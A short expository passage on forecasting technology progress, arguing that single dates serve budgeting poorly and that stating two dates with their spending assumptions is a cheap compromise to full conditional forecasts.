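Dates alone are a poor basis for choosing a budget, judging a proposed slowdown or looking decades ahead, but full conditional forecasts take a lot of work. Chan and Anadon needed at least 300 separate estimates, and they included questions about how one technology's progress would affect another's in just one survey, because those questions were so tiring. An easier compromise is to give two dates and the assumption behind each, such as "2040 if spending keeps doubling every three years, and 2060 if it stays at this year's level". This adds only one line, and readers can see how much the forecast depends on spending.
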